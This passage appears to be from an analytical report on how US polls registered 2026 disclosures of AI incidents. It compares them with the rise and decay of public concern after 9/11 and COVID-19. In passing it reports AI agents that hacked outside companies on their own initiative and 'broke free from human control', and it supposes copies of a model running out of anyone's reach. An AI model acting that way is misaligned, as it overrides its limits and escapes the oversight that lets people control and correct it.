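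Some experts immediately treated the OpenAI incident as a warning shot. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a 2025 book arguing that advanced AI would kill everyone, called it one in ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), published two days after the admission. In the same article, the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun was sceptical, noting that OpenAI needed to raise money and that investors take stories of dangerous models as a sign that the models are powerful. Others pointed out that OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards for the test, so the result should not have surprised anyone. Someone following the news closely could therefore have concluded either that AI was escaping human control or that a company had run a careless test and advertised the result.

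Politicians and the industry reacted strongly. In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI announced on August 7 that it would pause some testing of an unreleased model. On September 3 the lawmakers who sponsored three state laws on advanced AI called the models' behaviour a "warning shot to us all" (*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026).

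The largest response came on September 12. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay calling for a global slowdown, The New York Times reported in *Top AI Leaders call for slowing down AI development* (2026). Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had all endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei's plan included giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which OpenAI also promised. But *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) described other technology leaders as bristling at the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety by themselves.

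### Gallup's figures before and after

Gallup's July interviews ended on July 19, three days after Hugging Face's disclosure and two days before OpenAI's admission. The July poll was therefore conducted almost entirely before the news, and the August poll is the first from after it. The table combines Gallup (2026), which has results back to November 2025, with Gallup's later figures for "Advancement of computers/technology", its closest category to AI.

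| Gallup poll | Share naming technology | Events described above |
|---|---|---|
| November 3–25, 2025 | under 0.5% | Letter calling for a ban on superintelligence (October 22) |
| December 1–15, 2025 | 1% | – |
| January to March 2026 | under 0.5% each month | – |
| April 1–15 | 1% | – |
| May 1–17 | under 0.5% | – |
| June 1–15 | under 0.5% | Anthropic's call for a pause mechanism (June 4) |
| July 1–19 | under 0.5% | Hugging Face's disclosure (July 16) |
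| August | 1% | OpenAI's admission (July 21); disclosures by Anthropic, the AI Security Institute and Meta (July 30 to August 5) |
| September | 1% | Company leaders endorse a slowdown (September 12) |
| October 1–19 | 1% | – |

The share may have risen slightly. It reached 1% in only two of the nine polls up to July, but in all three after that. If the five readings of 1% were spread at random across the twelve monthly polls, the last three would all be 1% about one time in 22 (5/12 × 4/11 × 3/10). This is some evidence of a real increase, but not of its cause. A slow upward trend would produce the same pattern, and Blue Rose had already found AI gaining importance before the disclosures.

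Any increase was tiny. A published 1% could be anything from 0.5% to just under 1.5% before rounding. Three polls of about 1,000 people each, with a design effect of 2, carry as much information as 1,500 unweighted interviews. Even if all three results were close to 1.5%, a true average much above 2% would be very unlikely. In July the unrounded figure was about 0.25%, so the disclosures and everything else in those months together added less than two percentage points. AI would have needed between 22% and 32% to become the top concern.

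Gallup's August poll makes it very unlikely that a large burst in mentions of AI with a half-life of two weeks or more occurred between polls, but it could have missed a burst that collapsed within days. Gallup's August interviews ran from the 1st to the 20th in 2025, and a similar schedule in 2026 would put the middle of the poll about 20 days after OpenAI's admission. If mentions had jumped by ten points on July 21 and then faded with a half-life of two weeks, nearly four points would have remained on average during the interviews, enough for Gallup to show a clear rise. With a half-life of one week, only about 1.5 points would have remained, and sampling error could have hidden most of that. But people would have had to lose interest very fast for Gallup to miss a large burst, because new disclosures kept arriving until August 5.

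The worry didn't obviously move into the categories for jobs, terrorism or national security either, as each had 1% in both July and September. The question could detect changes during these months. Mentions of war in the Middle East rose from 3% in July to 5% in August and 7% in September, and mentions of the cost of living rose from 11% in July to 17% in October.

### Other news in the same months

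Gallup's polls compare the country before and after the disclosures, but a great deal else changed in between. Measuring the effect of the disclosures properly would require a control group, which the polls lack. A researcher would compare Americans who had heard about the disclosures with similar Americans who hadn't.

Some of the other news was also about AI. In an August 10 letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, US senator Sanders (2026) wrote that AI had been used for the first time to create new viruses, and he listed this danger before the hacking incidents. The employees' letter and the September calls for a slowdown also made the news. Data centres and jobs were in the news throughout, and either could lead people to say "technology" when Gallup called. Nobody can say how much of a rise from under 0.5% to 1% came from any one of these. But all of them would tend to increase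 mentions of AI, so they make it harder to argue that the disclosures had a large effect that something else hid.

The war with Iran and rising prices, on the other hand, could have lowered mentions of AI by giving people other problems to name. Mentions of the Middle East war rose by four points between July and September, and mentions of the cost of living rose by six points between July and October. Gallup's answers added up to 137% in October, so those ten points were about 7% of all answers. If they came out of every other category in proportion, AI would have lost roughly 7% of its mentions, and a share of 5% would have become about 4.6%. Increases of this size could not have reduced a big response to 1%, although people might well have named AI more often in a year without a war.

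A harder problem is that Gallup's question doesn't measure how many respondents had heard of the incidents. Sanders wrote that there was a new story "almost every day" about companies losing control of their AI, but he is a senator who follows the subject, so his impression is weak evidence of what most people read. Beside its July 23 report on the OpenAI break-in, ABC News listed three popular stories, two about the war with Iran and one about a young actress who had died in a car crash. This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates the other news competing for people's attention.

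Daily counts of news stories and internet searches would help explain the flat poll result. Most Americans may have heard that AI models had hacked companies on their own initiative and still thought other problems were more important, or the story may never have got far beyond people who read technology news. A sharp rise in searches for "Hugging Face" or "rogue AI" from July 21 would favour the first explanation, and little or no rise would favour the second. If people knew and were unmoved, another disclosure of the same kind would probably change little, but if they never heard, a disclosure that dominated the news for a fortnight could do more than the ones in 2026 did.

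### Did people become more worried?

An event could raise concern without changing salience, so the Gallup series can't show whether people became more worried about AI. Only a question asked with identical wording before and after the event can show that. Small differences in wording matter a lot. When Blue Rose asked about AI's long-term impact on society, 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic. On another question in the same slides, about AI's future development, 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic.

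Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides the best comparison. In September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34% thought it would do more good than harm. Quinnipiac describes this as little changed from its poll published on March 30, nearly four months before OpenAI's admission. All the disclosures and the calls for a slowdown came between the two polls.

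The question's wording limits what we can conclude from that. Someone could be alarmed by the Hugging Face break-in and still expect AI to help more than it hurts in daily life, because the break-in did not affect daily life. A question about AI systems acting outside human control would probably be more sensitive. On a question about dangers of that kind in the same September poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That figure is very high, and Quinnipiac's release presents it as following recent warnings about rogue AI agents. But it doesn't by itself show that concern rose, since it might have been almost as high in March.

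Another answer suggests that the incidents did not redirect people's fears very much. About two months after several companies disclosed that their agents had hacked outsiders without being told to, Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Of the respondents, 52% chose humans and 33% chose AI agents. There is no earlier figure for comparison, so the 33% may still have been an increase.

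Three pollsters asked whether AI was moving too fast, at different times and in slightly different words.

| Pollster and date | Too fast | Right pace | Too slow | Too fast, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose, early 2026 | 57% | 26% | 2% | 67% |
| YouGov, July 25–27 | 63% | 24% | 2% | 71% |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 64% | about 25% | 8% | 66% |

Most of the apparent rise of six or seven points in the second column after the disclosures disappears in the last column, which leaves out people who gave no opinion. In Blue Rose's poll 15% were not sure, whereas almost everybody in AP-NORC's gave an answer. The figure in YouGov (2026), whose interviews began four days after OpenAI's admission, is still slightly higher, but its margin of error was 3.3 points, and differences of four or five points are not unusual between pollsters who recruit people differently. These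 polls are compatible with either a small, brief rise in concern or no change.

The gap between the parties was wider in the later poll. In July, YouGov found that 68% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. Labow reports that AP-NORC found 76% and 54% in September. The polls' different methods could explain this too. If the gap did widen, some of the later change in opinion may have had more to do with the election campaign than with what AI systems had done.

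Pew could supply a better comparison if it repeated its July question about what voters wanted candidates to talk about. That survey ran from July 6 to 12 (Butler, 2026, *Economic issues are driving voter choice in 2026 midterms*), ending four days before Hugging Face's disclosure, so it would serve as a clean baseline. AI was not among the answers that reached 4%.

### The midterm elections

The midterm elections were held on November 3, fifteen weeks after OpenAI's admission. AI did not lead in any of the polls of voters' priorities described earlier. It had 35% in AP-NORC's October survey, and data-centre construction had 30% in Gallup's. YouGov found that the importance of inflation had reached a new high in early October, about three weeks after the company leaders called for a slowdown.

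These polls don't show whether AI had gained importance since the summer, because neither AP-NORC nor Gallup has an earlier result from the same question. The Argument and Punchbowl News recorded 6% in the spring, but their questions limited people to two or three issues, so the difference between 6% and 35% is not evidence of growth.

AI also gave neither party much of an advantage. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Only 31% approved of how President Trump was handling it. Candidates had less reason to campaign on AI if voters did not think either party had a better policy, and issues that candidates neglect get less news coverage during a campaign. Data centres were the exception, because candidates could promise to oppose a particular one.

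The election makes later polls harder to interpret. Brenan (2026), in *U.S. Satisfaction Drops to 18% as Republicans' Mood Sours*, found that Republicans had become less satisfied with the direction of the country since the vote. People unhappy with an election result may well name the government as the main problem, which would raise the share that mentions of AI would have to exceed. The August, September and October polls are therefore a better test of the effect of the summer's disclosures than polls from November onwards.

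### Evidence from other countries

A British government institute disclosed two of the incidents, but there is little evidence on opinion outside the United States. Gallup's survey of 107 countries ended in October 2025, before any of the incidents happened, so it can supply a baseline but can't show how the 2026 disclosures affected opinion. The main groups of problems in that survey were the economy, work, governance and safety, according to Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026).

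Britain is the most promising place to look for a rise. The monthly Ipsos Issues Index should detect a small increase more easily than Gallup's question, and British respondents were less exposed to the American midterm campaign and to American disputes over data centres. If mentions of AI rose more in Britain than in the United States between July and September 2026, the crowded American news would be a more plausible reason for Gallup's flat figures. If they did not rise in Britain either, the incidents themselves would be the more likely explanation.

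## Terrorist attacks: a fast rise and its decay

Nobody died in the AI incidents of 2026, so they are a poor guide to how Americans would answer Gallup after an attack that killed many people. Terrorism is the obvious *reference class*, a set of past cases similar enough to supply a starting estimate. The data are also good, because Gallup began asking its "most important problem" question every month in March 2001, six months before the attacks of September 11.

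### September 11 in the monthly polls

Gallup finished a poll on September 10, 2001, one day before the attacks that killed nearly 3,000 people. Under 0.5% of respondents named terrorism as the country's most important problem. When Gallup next asked the question, on October 11–14, 46% did. Another 10% named fear or the fear of war, and 8% named national security. Gillespie noted in *Terrorism Reaches Status of Korean and Vietnam Wars as Most Important Problem* that no American military action since Vietnam had concerned the public this much, and that terrorism had done so within weeks. An issue can therefore go from almost no mentions to first place in a month, so AI's 1% in October 2026 does not by itself rule out a similar rise.

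The table follows terrorism through the next three years, beside the two groups of answers that competed with it most.

| Gallup poll | Terrorism | War or fear of war | Any economic problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2001 | under 0.5% | 1% | 34% |
| September 7–10, 2001 | under 0.5% | 1% | 39% |
| October 2001 | 46% | 10% | 20% |
| November 2001 | 37% | 13% | 24% |
| December 2001 | 24% | 17% | 30% |
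| January 2002 | 23% | 8% | 33% |
| February 2002 | 24% | 9% | 40% |
| March 2002 | 22% | 12% | 29% |
| September 2002 | 19% | – | – |
| October 2002 | 32% | – | – |
| February 2003 | 10% | 35% | 46% |
| March 2003 | 13% | 29% | 38% |
| April 2003 | 9% | 16% | 48% |
| May 2003 | 8% | 7% | 52% |
| August 2003 | 12% | 5% | – |
| September 2003 | 12% | 11% | 45% |
| February 2004 | 11% | 14% | 46% |
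| March 2004 | 10% | 11% | 47% |
| April 2004 | 13% | 26% | 43% |
| September 2004 | 19% | – | – |
| October 2004 | 16% | 23% | 40% |
| November 2004 | 13% | 26% | 38% |

For the summer of 2002, Gallup's *Issues in the 2002 Election* (2002) gives a combined figure for terrorism, national security and fear of war. It rose from about 40% in March to nearly half in June, then fell to 30% in late July, so the decline was not steady.

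Terrorism was the top concern, by the single-category definition used here, from October 2001 to January 2002. It tied with "Economy in general" at 24% in February and led again in March, but the economy had overtaken it by September. Terrorism therefore stayed in first place for roughly half a year after the deadliest terrorist attack in history, and may have returned there in October 2002.

Pew Research Center asked its own open question less often and got similar results: 1% in May 2001, 24% in March 2002 and 9% in April 2003. But the two pollsters sometimes differed by several points, as in February 2003, when Pew found 16% and Gallup 10%.

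### What terrorism pushed aside

The attacks clearly displaced concern about the economy. The share of Americans naming any economic problem fell from 39% to 20% between the September and October polls, even though the country was in a recession and worry about the economy had been growing all summer.

Other issues lost even more, in proportion. Education fell from 11% to 3%, crime from 7% to 1%, health care from 5% to 1%, and drugs from 4% to under 0.5%. Gallup's categories add up to 125 answers per 100 people in September and 129 in October. (The printed October total of 108% leaves out the economic answers.) Terrorism, war, national security and a new worry about losing personal freedoms gained about 69 answers per 100 people, and everything else lost about 65. People named terrorism in place of other problems rather than in addition to them, so a forecaster has some reason to assume that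 a shocking AI event would lower the shares of competing issues.

The share of Americans naming the economy recovered quickly. By February 2002 it was 40%, slightly above its level before the attacks, although 24% were still naming terrorism. Smaller issues remained below their earlier levels, with education at 5% and crime at 2%. By then, continuing concern about terrorism seems to have drawn very little attention away from the economy. An AI event might likewise reduce the share naming the cost of living for a few months, but probably not for longer.

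The Iraq war later displaced terrorism in people's answers, as terrorism had displaced the economy. Mentions of war reached 35% in February 2003, when only 10% mentioned terrorism. But mentions of terrorism did not recover when mentions of war fell. By May, Gallup found war at 7% and terrorism at 8%, its lowest level since the attacks. Displacement can be permanent if an issue was already fading when another replaced it.

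### Estimating a half-life

A simple formula describes a sudden rise that fades to a new level:

share at time t = baseline + lasting rise + temporary rise × 2^(−t/half-life)

The baseline is the share before the event. The temporary rise is the part of the increase that fades, measured at t = 0. Half of it remains after one half-life, and a quarter after two. If there is also a lasting rise, the share levels off above the baseline, unlike the decline in Zhu's equation when there is no news coverage.

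The terrorism series can supply all three unknowns. The baseline was practically zero. From December 2001 to March 2002 the share stayed between 22% and 24%, so a first guess for the lasting rise is 23 points. That leaves a temporary rise of 46 − 23 = 23 points in mid-October, where t is set to zero. The half-life then follows from any later poll:

half-life = time elapsed × ln 2 / ln(temporary rise at the start / temporary rise left)

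Four weeks later, in November, 14 points of the temporary rise were left (37 − 23), which gives a half-life of 5.6 weeks. But in December, eight weeks after the start, only one point was left, which gives a half-life of 1.8 weeks. No single half-life fits both months. Minimizing the squared errors gives a lasting rise of 21 points, a temporary rise of 26 points and a half-life of about four weeks.

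| Poll | Weeks since October poll | Gallup | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2001 | 0 | 46% | 47% |
| November 2001 | 4 | 37% | 34% |
| December 2001 | 8 | 24% | 27.5% |
| January 2002 | 12.5 | 23% | 24% |
| February 2002 | 16.5 | 24% | 22.5% |
| March 2002 | 20.6 | 22% | 21.7% |

The errors are no larger than sampling error could produce, but a formula with three adjustable numbers can easily fit six polls. The errors also don't look random, because mentions fell slowly until November and then dropped by 13 points in a month, whereas the formula falls fastest at the beginning. Anthrax letters were in the news during October and early November and may have delayed the decline. The war category rose by four points in the December poll and then fell by nine, so some people may also have said "war" instead of "terrorism" that month.

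The formula fails over longer periods. It predicts that terrorism's share will stay at 21% indefinitely. The actual share was close to that in September 2002, at 19%, but it jumped to 32% in October and fell to 10% by February 2003. Gallup's *Nine Years After 9/11, Few See Terrorism as Top U.S. Problem* (2010) reports 11% in September 2006 and 1% in August 2010, and GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans' top concern* (2026) reports that it was still under 1% in August 2026. The rise that the formula treats as lasting stayed at its full size for about a year and at half that size for several years. For forecasts beyond a year, it would be safer to let the lasting rise shrink too, in steps that depend on what other problems appear.

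The curve also should not be extended back to September 11, because Gallup's October interviews began a month later. The formula would give 78% for that day, which could be roughly true, but no poll measured it. The 46% peak is only the highest share Gallup recorded, and the true peak may have been higher.

After the September 11 attacks, Americans' feelings of depression faded faster than their mentions of terrorism. AEI's *America and the War on Terrorism* (2008), a Washington think tank's collection of polls, includes five surveys in which Pew asked people whether they had felt depressed because of the attacks or the war on terrorism. The share who had was 71% in mid-September 2001, 42% at the start of October, 33% and then 29% in the middle of the month, and 24% in early November. Assuming the share would have settled at about 20%, its half-life was two weeks, compared with four weeks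 for mentions of terrorism. Polls about distress in the days after an AI attack would therefore poorly predict how soon people would stop mentioning AI.

### What kept terrorism on people's minds

The Cato Institute's *Public Opinion and Counterterrorism Policy*, by John Mueller and Mark Stewart, gives the fullest account of why fear of terrorism lasted. Just after the September 11 attacks, 58% of Americans were worried that they or a relative would become a victim of terrorism. That share fell to around 40% by the end of 2001 and stayed there for fifteen years. Mueller and Stewart found this puzzling because Islamist terrorists killed only about six people a year in the United States after 2001, and the second wave of attacks that intelligence officials expected never came.

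Salience behaved differently from concern. The same paper notes that terrorism rarely came up in answers about the country's most important problem once the wars, and then the economy, dominated those answers. In August 2010, when 1% of Americans named terrorism, 75% told Gallup that it was extremely or very important to their vote. AI had almost the same combination in October 2026, but terrorism reached it after a disaster, and AI has not had one.

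News coverage clearly helps produce short rises in concern. Gallup linked the 8% who named terrorism in January 2010 to widespread news about a man who had tried to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day. But concern can survive with hardly any coverage. Mueller and Stewart compare terrorism with the fear of American communists, whom about 40% of the public considered a great or very great danger in 1954. Twenty years later, 30% still did, although press attention had fallen to nothing. After an AI event, coverage would probably determine how long people kept naming AI unprompted, but have much less effect on how many said they were worried when asked.

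Evidence conflicts on whether official alerts raise public concern. Mueller and Stewart trace one of the later rises in concern to warnings of an imminent attack before the 2004 election. But a CBS News poll taken shortly after the government raised the alert level to orange found worry about a local attack at its lowest since September 11, and only 1% of respondents had changed their weekend plans because of the alert. In October 2001, Gallup found the public split 47% to 49% on whether such warnings had helped people or just scared them. Alerts may raise concern mainly when people have another reason to believe them.

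*Further attacks and plots.* After the anthrax letters, an airliner crashed in New York on November 12, 2001, and many people at first took it for terrorism. In December a man tried to set off a bomb in his shoe on a flight to Miami. Well over a hundred smaller cases followed over the years. Mueller and Stewart think these repeated cases may have kept reminding people of the danger. But mentions still dropped between November and December 2001, right after the crash.

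*Risk, Reaction, Elite Cues, and Perceived Threat* (Mueller, 2018) argues that the public mostly chooses its own fears, and that leaders find it easier to cater to a fear than to reduce it. Its best example is President Obama, who tried in early 2015 to persuade Americans that the Islamic State (ISIS) did not threaten the country's existence. A year later, 77% of those following the news about ISIS thought it did.

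That case shows leaders failing to calm people, but it is weaker evidence that they cannot keep an issue prominent, and the Gallup series gives some reason to think they can. The jump from 19% to 32% in October 2002 came during a midterm campaign in which terrorism was a good issue for Republicans. In July, 47% of those who named terrorism or a related problem trusted the Republicans more to handle it, and 31% trusted the Democrats more. Carlson (2003), in *Economy Tops Problem List; Terrorism Simmers*, credits the issue with helping Republicans gain seats in that election. Concern also became more partisan. In March 2002, supporters of the two parties named terrorism and war at about the same rate, but by April 2004, 22% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats named terrorism (Gallup, 2004). If fear arose only among the public, without leaders' influence, there would be less reason for it to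 divide along party lines, though Republicans may simply have been more receptive to it.

To explain why Americans stayed worried about terrorism after September 11, Mueller and Stewart put most weight on the enemy's being foreign. Americans saw Islamist terrorism as part of a large, hidden and hostile conspiracy based abroad, and nobody could convincingly announce that it was over. Mueller and Stewart's main comparison is the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, in which an American, Timothy McVeigh, killed 168 people. Afterwards more than 40% of Americans worried about becoming victims of terrorism, but that share fell considerably within a few years. They also point to the 1970s, when 60 to 70 terrorist incidents a year on American soil caused no great anxiety. But the number of deaths could explain some of the difference they attribute to a foreign enemy. September 11 killed almost eighteen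 times as many people as Oklahoma City, and the incidents of the 1970s killed only 72 people in total.

### Why most attacks never reached first place

A forecast based only on September 11 would be far too high, because that attack is an extreme case. The later events that Gallup linked to a rise in mentions better show what usually happens.

| Event | Deaths | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
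| September 11, 2001 | nearly 3,000 | under 0.5% | 46% |
| Madrid train bombings, March 2004 | 191 | 10% | 13% |
| London transport bombings, July 2005 | 52 | – | 17% |
| Failed airliner bombing, December 2009 | 0 | – | 8% |
| ISIS beheadings of American journalists, 2014 | 2 | about 1% | 4% |
| *Charlie Hebdo* attack, Paris, January 2015 | 12 | – | 8% |
| Paris and San Bernardino, November and December 2015 | at least 144 | 3% | 16% |

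Only two of the seven put terrorism first. The list also overstates how much attacks typically raise concern, because it leaves out attacks that produced no visible rise. Among the smaller events, the number of deaths doesn't predict the response well. More Americans named terrorism after a bomb failed to go off properly over Detroit than after two American journalists were murdered.

Riffkin (2015), in *Americans Name Terrorism as No. 1 U.S. Problem*, gives 19% as the highest share naming terrorism after the Madrid bombings, but that figure comes from September 2004, six months later. The bombs exploded on the last day of Gallup's March interviews. In April the share was 13%, three points higher than in March, which could be sampling error. Pew's figure fell from 14% in January to 8% in mid-July. The rise to 19% therefore fits the presidential campaign and the official warnings better than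 the bombings. Kiefer (2004), in *Elections Come and Go, Problems Remain*, reports that the share had fallen to 13% within days of the election.

The April poll also illustrates why it is hard for a foreign attack to increase mentions of terrorism. Violence in Iraq had just increased, the news was reporting the deaths of American soldiers, and mentions of the war rose from 11% to 26% that month. Most later attacks competed for attention with either that war or the economy, which 58% of Americans named at the end of 2008.

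Spaniards started from a very different baseline. In December 2003, three months before the Madrid bombings, more than half told the state polling institute CIS that fighting terrorism should be society's main aim, according to Expatica's *Fight against terrorism 'main aim of society'* (2004). The Basque separatist group ETA had been killing people in Spain for decades. CIS asked about aims rather than problems, so the figure isn't comparable with Gallup's, but it shows that a high share after an attack can be misleading without the share from before it.

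Terrorism barely registered in Gallup's US polls before 2001, which is surprising given the Oklahoma City bombing. This may be partly because Gallup was not yet asking the question every month and could have missed a brief rise in concern.

The attacks of 2015 made terrorism the top issue, as the others had not, for two reasons. First, they came close together, one of them on American soil, when fear of ISIS was already high. Second, no other single problem had a large share that year, so terrorism could lead with only 16%. Riffkin reported that terrorism rose to that level from 3%, while the share naming any economic problem fell from 39% to 21%. In October 2026, 16% would have put an issue third, behind the government and the cost of living. *Terrorism is now America's most important issue* (Frankovic, 2015) reported that terrorism also came first on YouGov's list of issues, for the first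 time in seven years of YouGov polls for *The Economist*.

Terrorism led the list for about a month. *Government, Economy Return as Most Important U.S. Problems* (Riffkin, 2016) reports that by early January 2016 the share naming terrorism had fallen to 9%, and the government and the economy were again the top answers. Assuming a baseline of 3% and no lasting rise, the fall from 13 extra points to six in about five weeks gives a half-life of four and a half weeks. If three of the extra points were going to last, the half-life was nearer three weeks. An error of three points in the January poll alone could move the estimate to anywhere from two to nine weeks. Still, the estimate agrees with the one from 2001, when the initial rise was more than three times as large, and four weeks is a reasonable starting value for the half-life of concern after a sudden attack.

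### Would people blame the attacker or the AI?

Suppose a group used AI to design a pathogen or plan an attack, and hundreds of people died. AI would become a top concern only if people answered Gallup's question with "AI". After past attacks, most people named the attacker's cause instead.

The hijackers of September 11 used airliners as weapons, but Gallup recorded nobody in October or November 2001 who named the advancement of technology as the main problem. This is a weak test of whether attacks raise concern about the technology used, because airliners were familiar. Guns are a better test because many Americans already wanted them restricted. In the month of the San Bernardino shooting, mentions of terrorism rose by 13 points, while mentions of guns rose by four, from 3% to 7%. The attacks may not explain all of the rise in mentions of guns, which had also been at 7% in October. After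 the Sandy Hook school shooting of December 2012, where there was no terrorist movement to blame, mentions of guns reached 6%.

If mentions of AI rose as mentions of guns did in 2015, AI would gain about one mention for every three that terrorism gained. After an attack as shocking as September 11, about 46% of Americans would then name terrorism and about 14% would name AI, up from 1%. This ratio is weak evidence because it comes from a single month, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Even so, AI would need a much larger share of the blame than guns got to overtake terrorism as the top concern.

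The public might blame AI for an attack in some circumstances. AI is new, and its makers have warned about such attacks, so journalists could easily focus on the technology. Blame would shift to AI most if no human had ordered the attack, because the word "terrorism" would not fit well. Quinnipiac's September poll found Americans less concerned about that possibility than about people using AI to do harm, but no AI agent had killed a large number of people by then.

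How the event ended would affect how long mentions lasted. Police caught McVeigh within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing, and a company might close the matter in much the same way by shutting down a faulty model. If copies of the model were still running on computers that nobody could find, AI would look more like the hidden enemy that Mueller and Stewart describe, and every new incident would remind people of it. Guns were still at 7% in January 2016, when terrorism had lost almost half its mentions, which is weak evidence that blame for a tool can outlast blame for an attacker.

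Party politics, however, is a reason to expect concern about AI to fade faster than concern about terrorism did. Republicans had an advantage on terrorism, so they had a reason to keep talking about it through two election campaigns. Neither party had a comparable advantage on AI in September 2026, though an attack could create one.

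## Pandemics: when a disease becomes the top problem and when it does not

COVID-19 peaked at almost the same share of answers to Gallup's question as terrorism did after the September 11 attacks, 45% in April 2020 against 46% in October 2001. The peaks were similar even though the attacks lasted a morning, while COVID-19 closed schools and workplaces across the United States and killed people for years. The two cases differed much more after their peaks, because mentions of COVID-19 repeatedly fell and rose again.

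### COVID-19 in Gallup's polls

The figures below come from a series of Gallup reports, the last of them Gallup's *Inflation Dominates Americans' Economic Concerns in March* (2022).

| Gallup poll | COVID-19 | Government |
|---|---|---|
| March 2–13, 2020 | 13% | 27% |
| April 1–14, 2020 | 45% | 20% |
| May 28–June 4, 2020 | 20% | 21% |
| July 1–23, 2020 | 30% | 23% |
| July 30–August 12, 2020 | 35% | – |
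| August 31–September 13, 2020 | 25% | 25% |
| November 5–19, 2020 | 28% | – |
| March 1–15, 2021 | 25% | 20% |
| April 1–21, 2021 | 20% | 14% |
| June 1–18, 2021 | 8% | 22% |
| July 6–21, 2021 | 12% | 17% |
| January 3–16, 2022 | 20% | 23% |
| February 1–17, 2022 | 13% | 20% |
| March 1–18, 2022 | 3% | 22% |

COVID-19 was the top concern in most of the polls from April 2020 to April 2021, a period about twice as long as terrorism had led. The exceptions were early June 2020, when it trailed the government by one point, and September, when The Hill's *More say Democrats better able to handle ‘most important problem’ facing US* (2020) reported a tie.

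The decay formula that roughly fits terrorism doesn't fit this series. The share fell from 45% to 20% in spring 2020, which implies a half-life of between six and seven weeks if it was heading towards zero. But it was back at 35% by August and did not settle below half its peak until April 2021, a year after that peak. The last decline sped up, with a half-life of about seven weeks between the January and February polls of 2022 and about two weeks between February and March.

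Competing news helps explain both falls. A police officer murdered George Floyd on May 25, 2020, and mentions of race relations rose from 1% in April to 19% in the next poll in the table. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. By March, 9% of Americans named that war and 17% named inflation.

COVID-19 displaced other issues. According to Gallup, mentions of health care as the top problem fell from 11% before the pandemic to 2% in July 2020, even though hospitals were in the news every day. Mentions of immigration fell from an average of 18% in 2019 to 1%.

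In April 2020, 74% of Americans thought the economy was getting worse, yet only 13% named any economic issue as the country's top problem. Gallup records the answers word for word, and few of those about the virus mentioned the economy. Gallup tentatively suggests that people saw the downturn as a result of COVID-19 and expected the economy to recover on its own once the medical crisis was over. If so, people who see one obvious cause behind several problems tend to name the cause.

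### January to April 2020

Experts raised the alarm well before the public did. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on January 30, 2020, nine days after US officials announced the country's first case. By then, China had closed off Wuhan, and American news organisations were covering the outbreak daily.

| Gallup poll | Named the virus | Thought the economy was getting better | What had happened by then |
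|---|---|---|---|
| February 3–16 | no figure | 61% | First US case; international emergency |
| March 2–13 | 13% | 47% | First US deaths; fall in share prices; national emergency declared on the last day |
| April 1–14 | 45% | 22% | Schools closed; most of the country under stay-at-home orders |

Gallup probably reported no February figure for the virus because too few people named it. UPI (2020) said that Gallup hadn't asked about the virus before March, but the question was open, so respondents could name any problem.

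On February 25, Nancy Messonnier of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention gave a much blunter warning, telling reporters that the disruption to everyday life could be severe. Share prices fell sharply that week, officials announced the first American death on February 29, and the virus dominated the news. The March poll therefore measured opinion after explicit expert warnings and very heavy coverage, but mostly before daily life had changed. The warnings, the coverage and the first deaths had together produced at most 13 of the eventual 45 points. Some of those 13 points may come from the last days of interviewing, when sports leagues were already suspending their seasons.

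The other 32 points may not all have come from closed schools and empty offices. Between the March and April polls, American deaths rose from about fifty to more than 20,000, and the president and every governor were talking mostly about the virus. In July 2020, mentions of the virus rose by ten points even though people were gradually returning to work. Gallup links that rise to worry about increasing infections. Disruption was probably necessary for the share to reach 45%, but the virus could regain attention without further disruption.

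The separate effect of news coverage is harder to measure because DeLeo and colleagues' quarterly data combine the first reports in January with the saturation coverage of March. But the Gallup polls show that weeks of coverage in January and February left the public's list of problems almost unchanged.

### Outbreaks that stayed in single digits

Three other outbreaks frightened Americans, but none came close to ranking as the top problem. The death and infection figures in the table are rounded official estimates, except for Ebola, which had few enough of both to count.

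| Outbreak | US deaths | People affected in the US | Disruption | Peak at Gallup | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | over 1 million | more than half had caught it by early 2022; nearly everyone's routine changed | about two years, on and off | 45% | 6–7 weeks at first; a year to stay below half |
| Swine flu (H1N1), 2009 | about 12,000 | about one in five caught it | scattered school closures, mostly brief | probably below 7% | – |
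| Ebola, 2014 | 2 | four people diagnosed, dozens quarantined | about three weeks, for those in quarantine | 5% | about 3 weeks |
| Zika, 2016 | very few | about 5,000 reported cases in the states | advice on travel and pregnancy | – | – |

The swine flu figure is an inference from Gallup's *Smaller Majority Calls Economy “Most Important Problem”*, which reports a poll from May 7–10, 2009, about two weeks after the outbreak became major news. Between 7% and 9% of people named each of the four leading non-economic problems, and flu was not one of them. Later that month, 21% told Pew Research Center that they had followed swine flu more closely than any other news, nearly as many as the 24% who chose the economy (*Public Tracks Economy, Media Focuses on Terror Debate*, 2009). In Gallup's poll, however, 69% had named an economic problem. Forecasters who have only measures of news interest could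 badly overestimate how important the public would consider an AI event.

Swine flu is also evidence that the number of people infected matters less than one might expect. Within a year, it had infected far more Americans than COVID-19 had by April 2020, when at most a few percent had caught COVID-19. The comparison favours changes in daily life as the explanation for the high share of people who named COVID-19 the top problem. It is not decisive, because swine flu was mild for most people who caught it and arrived in the middle of a financial crisis.

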